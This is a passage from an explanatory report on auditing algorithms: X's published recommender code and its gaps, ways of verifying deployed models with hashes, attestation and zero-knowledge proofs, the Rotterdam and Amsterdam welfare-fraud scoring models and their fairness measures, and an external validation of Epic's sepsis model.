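Another of Grok's labels records whether a post leans left, right or neither. According to a comment in the code, this label serves only for metrics and "does not affect the recommendations", and no filter, factor or model input in the release uses it. However, the program can count how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it serves and log the totals with the viewer's user ID. This logging is off by default. If X has turned it on, X holds a record of the political content each person sees, which comes close to the sensitive personal data that EU privacy law protects most strictly. Nothing in the release indicates who would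 read such a log.

Code reading complements studies of what the feed shows. Twitter's own researchers found that the algorithm boosted mainstream right-wing politics more than left-wing politics in six of the seven countries they compared. In 2024, an audit with fake accounts found that new users' default timelines leaned right during the American presidential campaign. Neither study could identify the cause. An auditor with the missing parts could check whether a lean came from the choice of candidate posts, the ranking weights, the paid checkmark or the selection of evergreen content.

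### Asking for the missing parts

The Digital Services Act may give researchers a way to request a platform's source code. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, including those from the design of their recommender systems. Article 40(4) gives vetted researchers access to the non-public data they need to study these risks. It does not mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that excludes code. Regulators can already require a platform to explain the design and logic of its recommender.

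A list of dead ends lets researchers replace a vague demand for transparency with specific requests. They can ask for the production values of the 30 weights, the definitions of Grok's labels with their error rates, and the setting of the logging switch. X may well refuse some of these requests because the information is a trade secret or because spammers could exploit it. Bekavac and Mayer accept that both concerns are real, but add that outsiders can't judge from the release whether either justifies a particular omission. A right of access doesn't guarantee access either, since another of the three breaches behind the €120 million fine concerned researchers' access to data.

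Meßmer and Degeling warned in 2023 that the Act lacked concrete rules for audits and that platforms could use this gap for "audit-washing", or audits that legitimize whatever a company already does. A partial release of code raises the same suspicion, since X chose what to publish and when. X had made only two substantive updates to this repository by the time of the audit, although Musk had said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours.

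### The 2026 rewrite

In January 2026, X published a rewritten recommender in a separate repository. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse it, because they had already started and X's help pages still pointed to the old one. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, Musk promised updates every four weeks and called the algorithm "dumb".

The new program is simpler to read and leaves even more to a model. In the documentation for its May update, X (2026) says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. A neural network called Phoenix, adapted from an early version of Grok, uses what a user has liked, answered, shared or blocked to predict 15 possible reactions to each candidate post. The score is again a weighted sum of the predictions, with negative weights for four reactions, such as blocking the author or reporting the post. Phoenix scores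 each post independently of the other candidates in the batch.

The May update also included a small trained version of Phoenix, so outsiders can run the whole process from retrieval to ranking, which the older repository never allowed. They can now run black-box experiments on an ordinary computer. But the published model has only two layers, and X calls it "mini", so its rankings are a poor guide to those of the live model.

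X published the ranking weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as liking it. The release also included the code of the filters that limit a post's visibility, and made the published codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Slashdot. X also began testing a tool that shows people any labels on their account or posts that might limit their reach (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). X has therefore filled, for the new system, perhaps the most important gap in what it published about the old one.

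Later releases have kept the published weights current. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by the user Mick on the early December release, lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested", compared with −43.2 for "not interested" in August. Bekavac and Mayer had asked for releases that stay up to date with the production system, and a dated series of weights nearly meets that request.

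With these weights, a post's score still depends so much on the model that a difference of half a percentage point in one prediction can make it negative. Suppose Phoenix gives a viewer a 50% chance of liking a post, which adds 0.354 to the score. If it also predicts a 0.5% chance that the viewer will click "not interested", the penalty is 0.279 and the total stays positive. At 1%, the penalty is 0.557 and the total is negative. No one can check the "not interested" prediction without the live model.

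An anonymous guide to the August code, *What's missing*, lists the trained weights of the live Phoenix among the omissions, along with the prompts for the language model that classifies posts and several cut-off values that X had blanked out. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, similarly doubts that publishing part of the code brings clarity while Grok's role remains unclear. Mick ran into a typical Class II problem in December. X now labels posts that fish for replies, and its published description of the label implies that predicted replies no longer earn such posts any points. The last switch needed to activate this is missing from the public code. Mick thinks it is probably on, but readers can't confirm that from the code.

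### Whether the published code is the code in use

All these findings concern published files, and X's servers could be running different code. Two different repositories have been called X's algorithm in 2026, and a reader cannot tell from either which one produces users' feeds. Bekavac and Mayer make no claim about which parts of the code are active in production. In July 2026, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), he also said he would invite outside reviewers to verify that the running system matches it. Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that earlier offers of this kind had fallen short.

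Reviewers would need a way to compare the code X published with the code on its servers. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string, and with a good formula nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same hash. If a file on X's server has the same hash as the published file, the two files are the same.

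Servers, however, run machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code. Compiling the same source twice often gives different files, for instance because the compiler inserts the date or a folder name. A reproducible build removes such differences. The company publishes its source with the exact tools and settings, and anyone who compiles it with them gets a byte-for-byte identical file. Reviewers can then build the program themselves and compare its hash with that of the program on the server.

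Outsiders still have to learn the server's hash from someone, and if X reports it, they have to trust X again. With hardware attestation, a chip reports the hash instead. The outsider sends the server a fresh random number. A protected part of the processor computes the hash of the loaded program, then signs both the hash and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hash with the one from the reproducible build. Because the random number is new each time, the server can't replay an old answer.

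With this method the program runs at nearly its normal speed, but the outsider must trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has broken into the protected part. The hash also covers only what the chip measured. X could change the weight for "not interested" in a settings file without altering the program, so the measurement would have to include the settings and the model's weights. A valid measurement from one server also doesn't show what runs on another, which may be the one that builds a given user's feed.

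### Proving an output without showing the model

Hashes and attestation can confirm that X uses a particular model, but outsiders cannot check a ranking for themselves unless X shows them the model. A zero-knowledge proof is an alternative to disclosure, since it lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for using such proofs in audits and cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a reason. Volkswagen's software recognised the test and behaved differently on the road, and a company could similarly build a model that behaves differently when it is audited.

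The company first publishes a commitment to its model. This is a short string which, like a hash, fixes the weights without disclosing them. Later it announces that the model turned an input *x* into an output *y*, and proves that it knows secret weights *w* for which

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*.

Here *C* is the model's calculation, written as a long series of additions and multiplications. *C* also recomputes the commitment from *w* and checks that it matches the published one, so the company can't substitute different weights. The company does have to disclose the model's design, because whoever checks the proof needs to know *C*.

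The calculation uses whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a very large prime. Decimal weights must therefore be scaled and rounded, so 0.708 might become 708. Some steps in a neural network are neither additions nor multiplications, such as the common step of replacing negative numbers with zero. For these, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table prepared beforehand.

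The prover encodes all the intermediate results in a polynomial, commits to it, and lets the verifier test it at a few random points. This avoids checking the work line by line, which would take as long as running the model and would expose the weights. A few points are enough because two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is one million and the prime has 77 digits, a false polynomial has at most one chance in 10⁷⁰ of passing at a random point. The prover can also derive the points from a hash of its earlier messages, because it cannot control the hash's output in practice. The proof is then a file that anyone can check without contacting the company.

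In 2024, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proposed ZKAUDIT, which extended the idea from single outputs to training. It proves that a committed model was trained on committed data. It can then be used to answer questions about either one, such as whether a platform suppresses certain content or whether the training data included a copyrighted work. It worked for MobileNet v2, a small image classifier with about 3.5 million weights, and for a type of recommender model. A language model with 7 billion weights is 2,000 times the size of MobileNet v2.

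Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, and most later systems save money by giving up some certainty. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare several of them:

| System | How it saves effort | Reported cost or speed | What the auditor gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc | Short "receipts" based on commitments and statistical arguments | Up to 10,000 times faster than approaches based on hash commitments | Receipts grow with the confidence required |
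| IMMACULATE | Full proofs for a random sample of requests only | Average cost falls in line with the sampling rate | A statistical guarantee in place of a proof for each request |
| Priveri | Several parties compute jointly, with hidden test inputs | 22.1 seconds per token on Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-weight language model | Certainty, and protection if the parties collude |

A token is a word or part of one, so at Priveri's speed an answer of 200 tokens would take well over an hour to prove. X's software considers some 1,700 posts each time a user opens the timeline. Proving every feed at such speeds is infeasible, and Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, where a regulator asks about particular decisions and can wait. The software that coordinates their own proofs adds a stable overhead, which becomes negligible for larger models compared with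 the proving itself.

Sampling looks better suited to a social network. Suppose X had to prove how it processed one request in 1,000, chosen at random, and secretly used a different model for one request in 100. Each request would have one chance in 100,000 of exposing the switch. The auditor would have about a 10% chance of catching it over 10,000 requests, but would be almost certain to catch it over a million. IMMACULATE also links the records of all requests in a chain of hashes, so the company cannot rewrite the unsampled records after learning which requests it must prove.

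Even a perfect proof shows only that a particular calculation took place. The user still has to compare the proven output with the feed on the screen, because X could prove one ranking and display another. The proof is also valid if the committed model is unfair or inaccurate. Auditors can ask for proofs of some broader properties. For instance, Toreini and colleagues built a system that verifies measures of fairness between groups without revealing the model, and ran it with more than 1,000 participants. But someone must first decide which measure to prove and whose data to use.

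The proof also does not establish that its inputs are correct. If Grok wrongly labels a news report as spam, X could still prove that its filter handled the label correctly by removing the post.

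## Welfare-fraud scoring in Rotterdam and Amsterdam: data, code and model inspected together

Rotterdam and Amsterdam each built a model to find errors and fraud in welfare claims, and both let outsiders see much more than X did, which published code but withheld its live model. Rotterdam gave journalists its code and trained model and, by accident, most of its training data. Amsterdam disclosed its code and several versions of its model, and ran the journalists' tests on records it could not legally share.

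A national scandal over childcare benefits was the background to both cities' work. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who received the benefits. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

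### How the Rotterdam files came out

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. Between 2017 and 2021 the city used a model it had developed with the consultancy Accenture to rank them by a risk score between 0 and 1. It investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 a year on average. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address, while others received home visits, during which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to a cut in benefits or a large repayment demand.

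Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries for material on systems like this one. Only Rotterdam handed over a trained model. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, it took nearly two years to get everything needed for the investigation, which Lighthouse published with the magazine WIRED in 2023. The city first released the source code used for training, a list of variables, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. It later released the trained model as a file that anyone could run in the programming language R.

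Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page with a chart of each variable. The page's code contained the individual records behind the charts, but not names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city reported the mistake to its privacy officer and asked the journalists to delete the records. The journalists kept the records for the analysis, relying on the exemptions for journalism in European data protection law, and planned to delete them after publication. The records did not include the outcome of each investigation, which limited what the journalists could test.

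The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had already criticised the model in April 2021. Its report, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), said that nobody could trace which ethical choices the developers had made, and that people called in for an investigation could not find out what part the algorithm had played. The auditors also warned that using low literacy as an input might bias the model's results. Rotterdam suspended the model in mid-2021, well before the journalists published, although later accounts often credit them with stopping it.

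### Whom the city had investigated

The training data contained 12,707 past investigations, according to PS News (2023), which reprinted the WIRED story. Rotterdam had chosen some people for investigation at random and others because of anonymous tips or as part of "theme" investigations into a particular group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the training cases were labelled "unlawful", but when the city checked people at random, it found something unlawful in only about 21% of cases.

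Such a mixture can bias a model even if every investigator is fair. Suppose that tips lead to a finding in 60% of cases and random checks in 20%, for women and men alike. If 80 of 100 women in the data were selected through tips and 20 through random checks, 52 of them carry the label. If the proportions are reversed for men, 28 of 100 do. A model trained on these records would learn to rate women as nearly twice as risky, although the difference comes entirely from how the city selected people. Braun and colleagues could not tell which groups this had affected in Rotterdam, because they did not know how each person had been selected.

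They could, however, check whether the data underrepresented any group. A representative dataset of this size would have included about 880 people under 27, but Rotterdam's had 52. Age nonetheless had nearly three times the impact of any other variable in the model, and younger people received higher scores.

The label covered much more than fraud. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the municipality's report on the model's development, a case counted as unlawful if investigators had reclaimed any money, or had ended or adjusted the benefit. The rule as printed does not distinguish between increases and reductions. The developers could not always establish intent from their data, so an honest mistake counted the same as a deliberate lie.

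The developers caught one serious fault in their data. Their first extract dated from after the investigations had ended, and a model trained on it scored 100% on test cases because the outcomes were among its inputs. They deleted the outcome fields, but the next model linked addresses outside Rotterdam, such as in Breda or Suriname, to an unusually high rate of unlawful benefits. Investigators had almost certainly discovered these addresses and entered them afterwards. The team then rebuilt each person's record as it had stood just before the investigation. A performance test alone would have rated the faulty model highly, because the test cases had the same defect as the training cases.

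### What the variables stood for

The model the journalists obtained, which Rotterdam used in 2020 and 2021, had 315 input variables. Dozens recorded a person's appointments and other contacts with the welfare office. Others were caseworkers' judgements, including comments on physical appearance.

During development, Rotterdam also tried to extract information from caseworkers' written notes. A program reduced each word to its stem and counted how often about 1,400 common words appeared in a person's file. Adding these counts left accuracy on the test cases at 68% and lowered the share of correct predictions among the 500 highest scores from 90% to 89%.

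About 20 of the 315 variables concerned language. One recorded which language a person spoke, with codes for 265 languages. Many people had the code 0, which Rotterdam admitted it did not understand, and they were over-represented among those with high scores. Language is a typical proxy, so closely related to ethnicity that a model can treat ethnic groups differently without any record of ethnicity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people as high-risk by language to be indirect discrimination on the basis of origin.

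Some stand-ins are much harder to spot. An empty comment field could suggest that someone spoke little Dutch, because caseworkers were less likely to write anything about such people in fields such as "attitude". When the journalists built the profile of a migrant worker, leaving these comments out raised his score slightly.

Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified the model's biases by scrutinising its categories before using it. That seems right for the language variables and the comments on appearance, since a list of variable names was enough to raise concern. But a list does not show the size or even the direction of an effect. Few readers of the list would have guessed, for example, that Turkish speakers were under-represented among the high scores.

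The journalists also found a script in the code that checked whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script, but said that similar internal tests had revealed bias and that it had changed the choice of variables four times before giving up in 2021. In a 2022 answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government said that, according to Rotterdam, the city looked critically at whether variables were discriminatory. The city accepted that it needed to keep better records of these checks.

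*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) contains the advice of an independent committee that reviewed Rotterdam's variables one by one. The NGO Algorithm Audit convened the committee, whose advice is not binding. The committee accepted age, which had the largest effect on the scores, along with missed appointments, reminders to send in documents and type of household. It rejected gender, postcode, low literacy, number of children, visits to a psychologist, assertiveness and "professional appearance".

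### Changing one thing about a person

Rotterdam's model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree contained up to nine questions about a person, such as whether the person was female, and each answer determined the next question until the path ended at a number. During training, each new tree was built to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. To score a person, the model added up the 500 numbers and scaled the total to between 0 and 1. An auditor could read all the questions, at most 4,500, and still not know how a given person's score would change if one answer were different.

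To test the effect of gender, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the training data, listing everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and left the rest of each record unchanged. They ran the model on both copies and counted how many people passed the threshold for the riskiest 10%. People were 1.25 times as likely to pass it when listed as women as when listed as men.

The real women in the data scored on average only 0.01 higher than the real men, but changing gender alone made a difference of almost 0.02. Other characteristics of the women must have partly offset the penalty for being female. Real parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.7, but changing the data to give everyone one child raised that group's size by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the parents' disadvantage came from characteristics that tend to go with parenthood, such as having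 been in a relationship.

Changing several variables together had much larger effects. People were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged when all the relevant variables were set to poor Dutch as when they were set to good Dutch. When the journalists changed everyone's data to describe a migrant mother, more than 26% passed the threshold, over five times as many as when they changed it to describe a single Dutch man.

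Such tests can produce people who do not exist, such as a parent well over 60 with a small child, and a model's score for them means little. To reduce this problem, the journalists searched the source code and data for rules that link variables, and found more than 130. For example, a parent must have at least one child, so they always changed those two fields together. They also repeated the tests on artificial records with similar statistical patterns and got mostly similar results. The exact ratios still apply only to the skewed training data, not to Rotterdam's welfare recipients as a whole.

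The evidence on how well the model worked is mixed, but it seems to have done better than chance. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it 50% better than random selection, though Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's accuracy curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". An earlier version also beat chance in a 2017 pilot, in which the city investigated 151 people with high scores and a randomly chosen control group. The city ended the benefit or reclaimed money in about 40% of the high-score cases and 30% of the control cases, so about six in ten of the people the model singled out were investigated without either result. It ended benefits in 22% of the high-score cases and 9% of the control cases, a statistically significant difference.

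### Two measures of fairness

Braun and colleagues did not have the outcomes of the investigations, so they could compare only the share of each group that the model flagged. If the shares are equal, the model satisfies statistical parity. But if one group makes more errors, an accurate model will flag a larger share of its members. Amsterdam chose a different measure for its own system, the share of each group that the model flags wrongly.

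Suppose a city receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and that 15 in group A and 5 in group B contain a serious error. A model flags 20 applications in each group, including all those with errors. It satisfies statistical parity, but it wrongly flags 5 people in group A and 15 in group B. A more accurate model could not correct this imbalance while still flagging 20 in each group, because only 5 applications in group B contain errors.

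The city could have the model flag just 10 applications in group B, the 5 with errors and 5 others. The share wrongly flagged would then be 5% in both groups, but the model would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B. Flags would also be less reliable in group B, where half would be mistaken, compared with a quarter in group A.

A short formula shows why some of these conflicts are unavoidable. Let *p* be the share of a group whose applications contain an error, *s* the share of those errors that the model catches, and *d* the share of its flags that are mistaken. The share of error-free applicants whom it wrongly flags is then

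*p*/(1 − *p*) × *s* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

If *s* and *d* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, this share must differ too, unless the model flags no one by mistake or catches nothing. An auditor who reports that a model is "fair" therefore has to say by which measure.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019 and tried to avoid the mistakes of earlier systems. Rotterdam's model had ranked people who already received welfare, whereas Smart Check screened new applications and flagged some for investigation. Caseworkers had previously done this screening. Investigators would then decide whether anything was wrong with the flagged applications. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

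Amsterdam's Smart Check model had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as obvious stand-ins such as postcodes. It trained the model, an explainable boosting machine, on 3,400 past investigations. This type of model calculates a separate contribution for each input, and sometimes for a few pairs of inputs, then adds them up. An official can see how much each input added to an applicant's score, which nobody could easily do with Rotterdam's 500 trees. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

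Amsterdam shared its model as soon as journalists from Lighthouse, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* asked for it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how they worked around the privacy rules. The journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on real applications and returned only the totals for each group. This gave them the outcomes they had lacked in Rotterdam, but they had to trust the city's figures. Amsterdam also could not fully reproduce its earlier results, though the differences did not change the conclusions.

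The totals for the first version of the model show how much depends on the choice of measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of error-free applicants wrongly flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were mistaken | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants by the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones in this dataset were labelled as deserving investigation. People assigned these labels, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the investigators' judgement rather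 than differences between applicants, and none of the four measures can separate these effects.

Amsterdam decided to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the share of mistaken flags was too narrowly concerned with the model's efficiency.

### Testing and correcting the model in advance

Before the model affected anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do before they automate a task. Unlike the model, the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch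 nationals more often.

The city then reweighted the training data so that some cases counted more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The developers can multiply the 40 by 1.25 and the 60 by about 0.83, so that each group has 50 weighted cases that deserved investigation. They adjust the remaining cases in the opposite direction. The weighted data then show no overall connection between nationality and risk, which makes the model less likely to use other inputs as stand-ins for nationality. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions as in this example.

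After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were mistaken grew. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, a gap the city had not looked for, and the reweighting widened it. Mathematically, a model cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once when groups differ, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports overstates this limit when it compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

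Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model might treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Such combinations multiply too quickly for any test to cover them all, and many would contain too few people for a reliable result.

### The pilot and the reversed bias

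In 2023 Amsterdam tested the reweighted Smart Check model on nearly 1,600 live applications over a few months. The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

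The model flagged too many people because more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A threshold that worked on the training data was therefore too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it.

Lighthouse Reports found the reversal harder to explain. For nationality, one possible explanation is that the correction fitted the old records too closely, removing a gap that new applicants may not have had. Suppose that on the old records the original model wrongly flagged 12% of Dutch and 16% of non-Dutch applicants, and that reweighting moved both figures to 14%. If the original model would have wrongly flagged 14% of each group among the new applicants, the same correction would produce 16% for Dutch and 12% for non-Dutch applicants.

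The reweighting can't directly explain the change for women, because the city had not reweighted for gender, but it may have shifted the balance indirectly, as it did for parents. Chance may also have played a part, since the pilot was small. If 800 women and 800 men had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, women would have been 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. A difference at least that large would arise about 18% of the time even if the model treated both groups the same. The same 22% difference would be stronger evidence of a real difference if it were based on more wrongful flags.

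In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council he had decided to stop the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, would have liked about 12 more months to test and improve the model. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

### Whether a better result would have been enough

Some critics' objections to Smart Check did not depend on the pilot's results. Amsterdam's Participation Council, whose 15 members include welfare recipients and their advocates, had persuaded the city to drop age and reduce the number of variables, but in March 2022 it still called for the project to end. It said that about 3% of applications were fraudulent and considered it disproportionate to score everyone to find them. De Zwart thought the city had applied every tool that advocates of responsible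 AI recommend to "fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that a government can legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

Rotterdam's council had faced similar demands in April 2021, when the trade union FNV and a civil rights platform asked it to halt risk profiling until it was clear whether the practice could be lawful, and to help people with their paperwork instead (FNV, 2021).

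Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it was also a choice, because the city went back to caseworkers it had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing system discriminated, and said her group had always said so. She and other advocates wished the city had concentrated on what they saw as the real problems, such as the rising cost of living and welfare recipients' sense that the city distrusted them.

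El Aazani and colleagues' committee would allow profiling under strict conditions. These include mixing selection methods, with some random checks, and using models simple enough to explain, which Rotterdam's type of model was not. The committee would also allow more variables if the purpose were to help people fix mistakes rather than catch them out. An auditor cannot determine that purpose from the code or the weights, because the same score can lead to an offer of help or a home visit.

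Amsterdam had promised fewer investigations and better-targeted ones. The pilot delivered neither, which was reason enough to stop, so the city did not have to settle the question of principle. A successful pilot could have shown that Smart Check was at least as fair as the caseworkers by the measure the city had chosen, but it could not have answered de Zwart, who would object even to a perfectly even-handed model. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, later ruled out using AI to evaluate applicants again.

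Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports that the organisation wants a ban on risk profiling by governments and an immediate halt until then, partly because there is so little evidence that it works. The two pilots give some support to this point about evidence, since Rotterdam's model improved only modestly on random checks and Amsterdam's barely improved on caseworkers.

The national benefits agency uses an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and offers them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. In 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit worried that fraud investigators could use what these parents told their advisers. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), the agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public register.

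That register is supposed to let citizens see which algorithms the government uses. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), an article on a news site for local government, reports that many of the register's entries are incomplete. The Algorithm Register's entry for Amsterdam's Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, lists the system as "out of use". The text, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing whom to investigate. It does not mention the pilot's results.

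## The Epic sepsis model: testing accuracy on hospital records

Amsterdam tried out Smart Check on live applications before deciding whether to rely on it. By contrast, hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, before any journal had published an independent test of it. When University of Michigan researchers published one in 2021, they wrote that "only limited information is publicly available about the model's performance", as quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*.

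Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. About one in three people who die in American hospitals has it. Early antibiotics save lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis. Epic Systems included the sepsis model in the software it sells, which many hospitals use to keep patient records. By 2021, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals used the model.

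The first version of the model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It adds up weighted items from the patient's record and converts the sum into a probability, which it updates every 15 or 20 minutes. The score runs from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that it is the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Many hospitals alerted staff at a score of 5 or 6.

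Epic built the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 7, 3 and 2. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the area is 5/6, or 0.83. The area is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

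### The Michigan test

Andrew Wong, Singh and their colleagues carried out an external validation, which tests a model on patients from somewhere other than where its developers got their data. They took the model's scores for 27,697 adults during 38,455 stays at Michigan's university hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared them with what happened to the patients.

No single laboratory test can establish whether someone has sepsis, so the team counted patients who met either of two definitions. The first was the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The second required a diagnosis code for sepsis, plus two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The team used the hospital's alert threshold of 6 and ignored scores from after the onset of sepsis.

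The published totals are enough to rebuild the full table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model detects, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert, here 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%. The positive predictive value is the share of patients with an alert who have sepsis, here 843 of 6,971, or 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who do not have sepsis, was 95%, compared with the 93% accuracy of declaring every patient free of sepsis.

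The area under the curve was 0.63, well below the range Epic had reported. News reports often misinterpreted this as the model being right 63% of the time. Its overall accuracy, which includes the cases where it correctly gave no alert, was higher than 63%, but the share of its alerts that were correct was far lower.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning needed before a hospital uses the model. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, but attending doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold with fewer false alarms.

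Michigan's threshold was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. Raising it would have reduced false alarms, but it could only have lowered the share of cases caught, which was already one in three. No threshold could have improved the area under the curve, which depends on how the model ranks patients. The first version had fixed weights, so a hospital could not retrain it on its own patients. In a later study described by EHRIntelligence, higher thresholds reduced false alarms, but the model missed more cases than the researchers thought acceptable and its alerts came even later.

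Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis, triggered an alert and did not get antibiotics in time. They make up 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases, not 7% of the patients treated late, as Pew and others describe them. A fairer figure is the share of late-treated patients whom the model flagged. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still received timely antibiotics. About 680 therefore had neither an alert nor timely treatment, so the model flagged 183 of roughly 870 late-treated patients, or 21%. That is three times the usual figure, though the hospital would have had to respond to 38 alerts for each of the 183.

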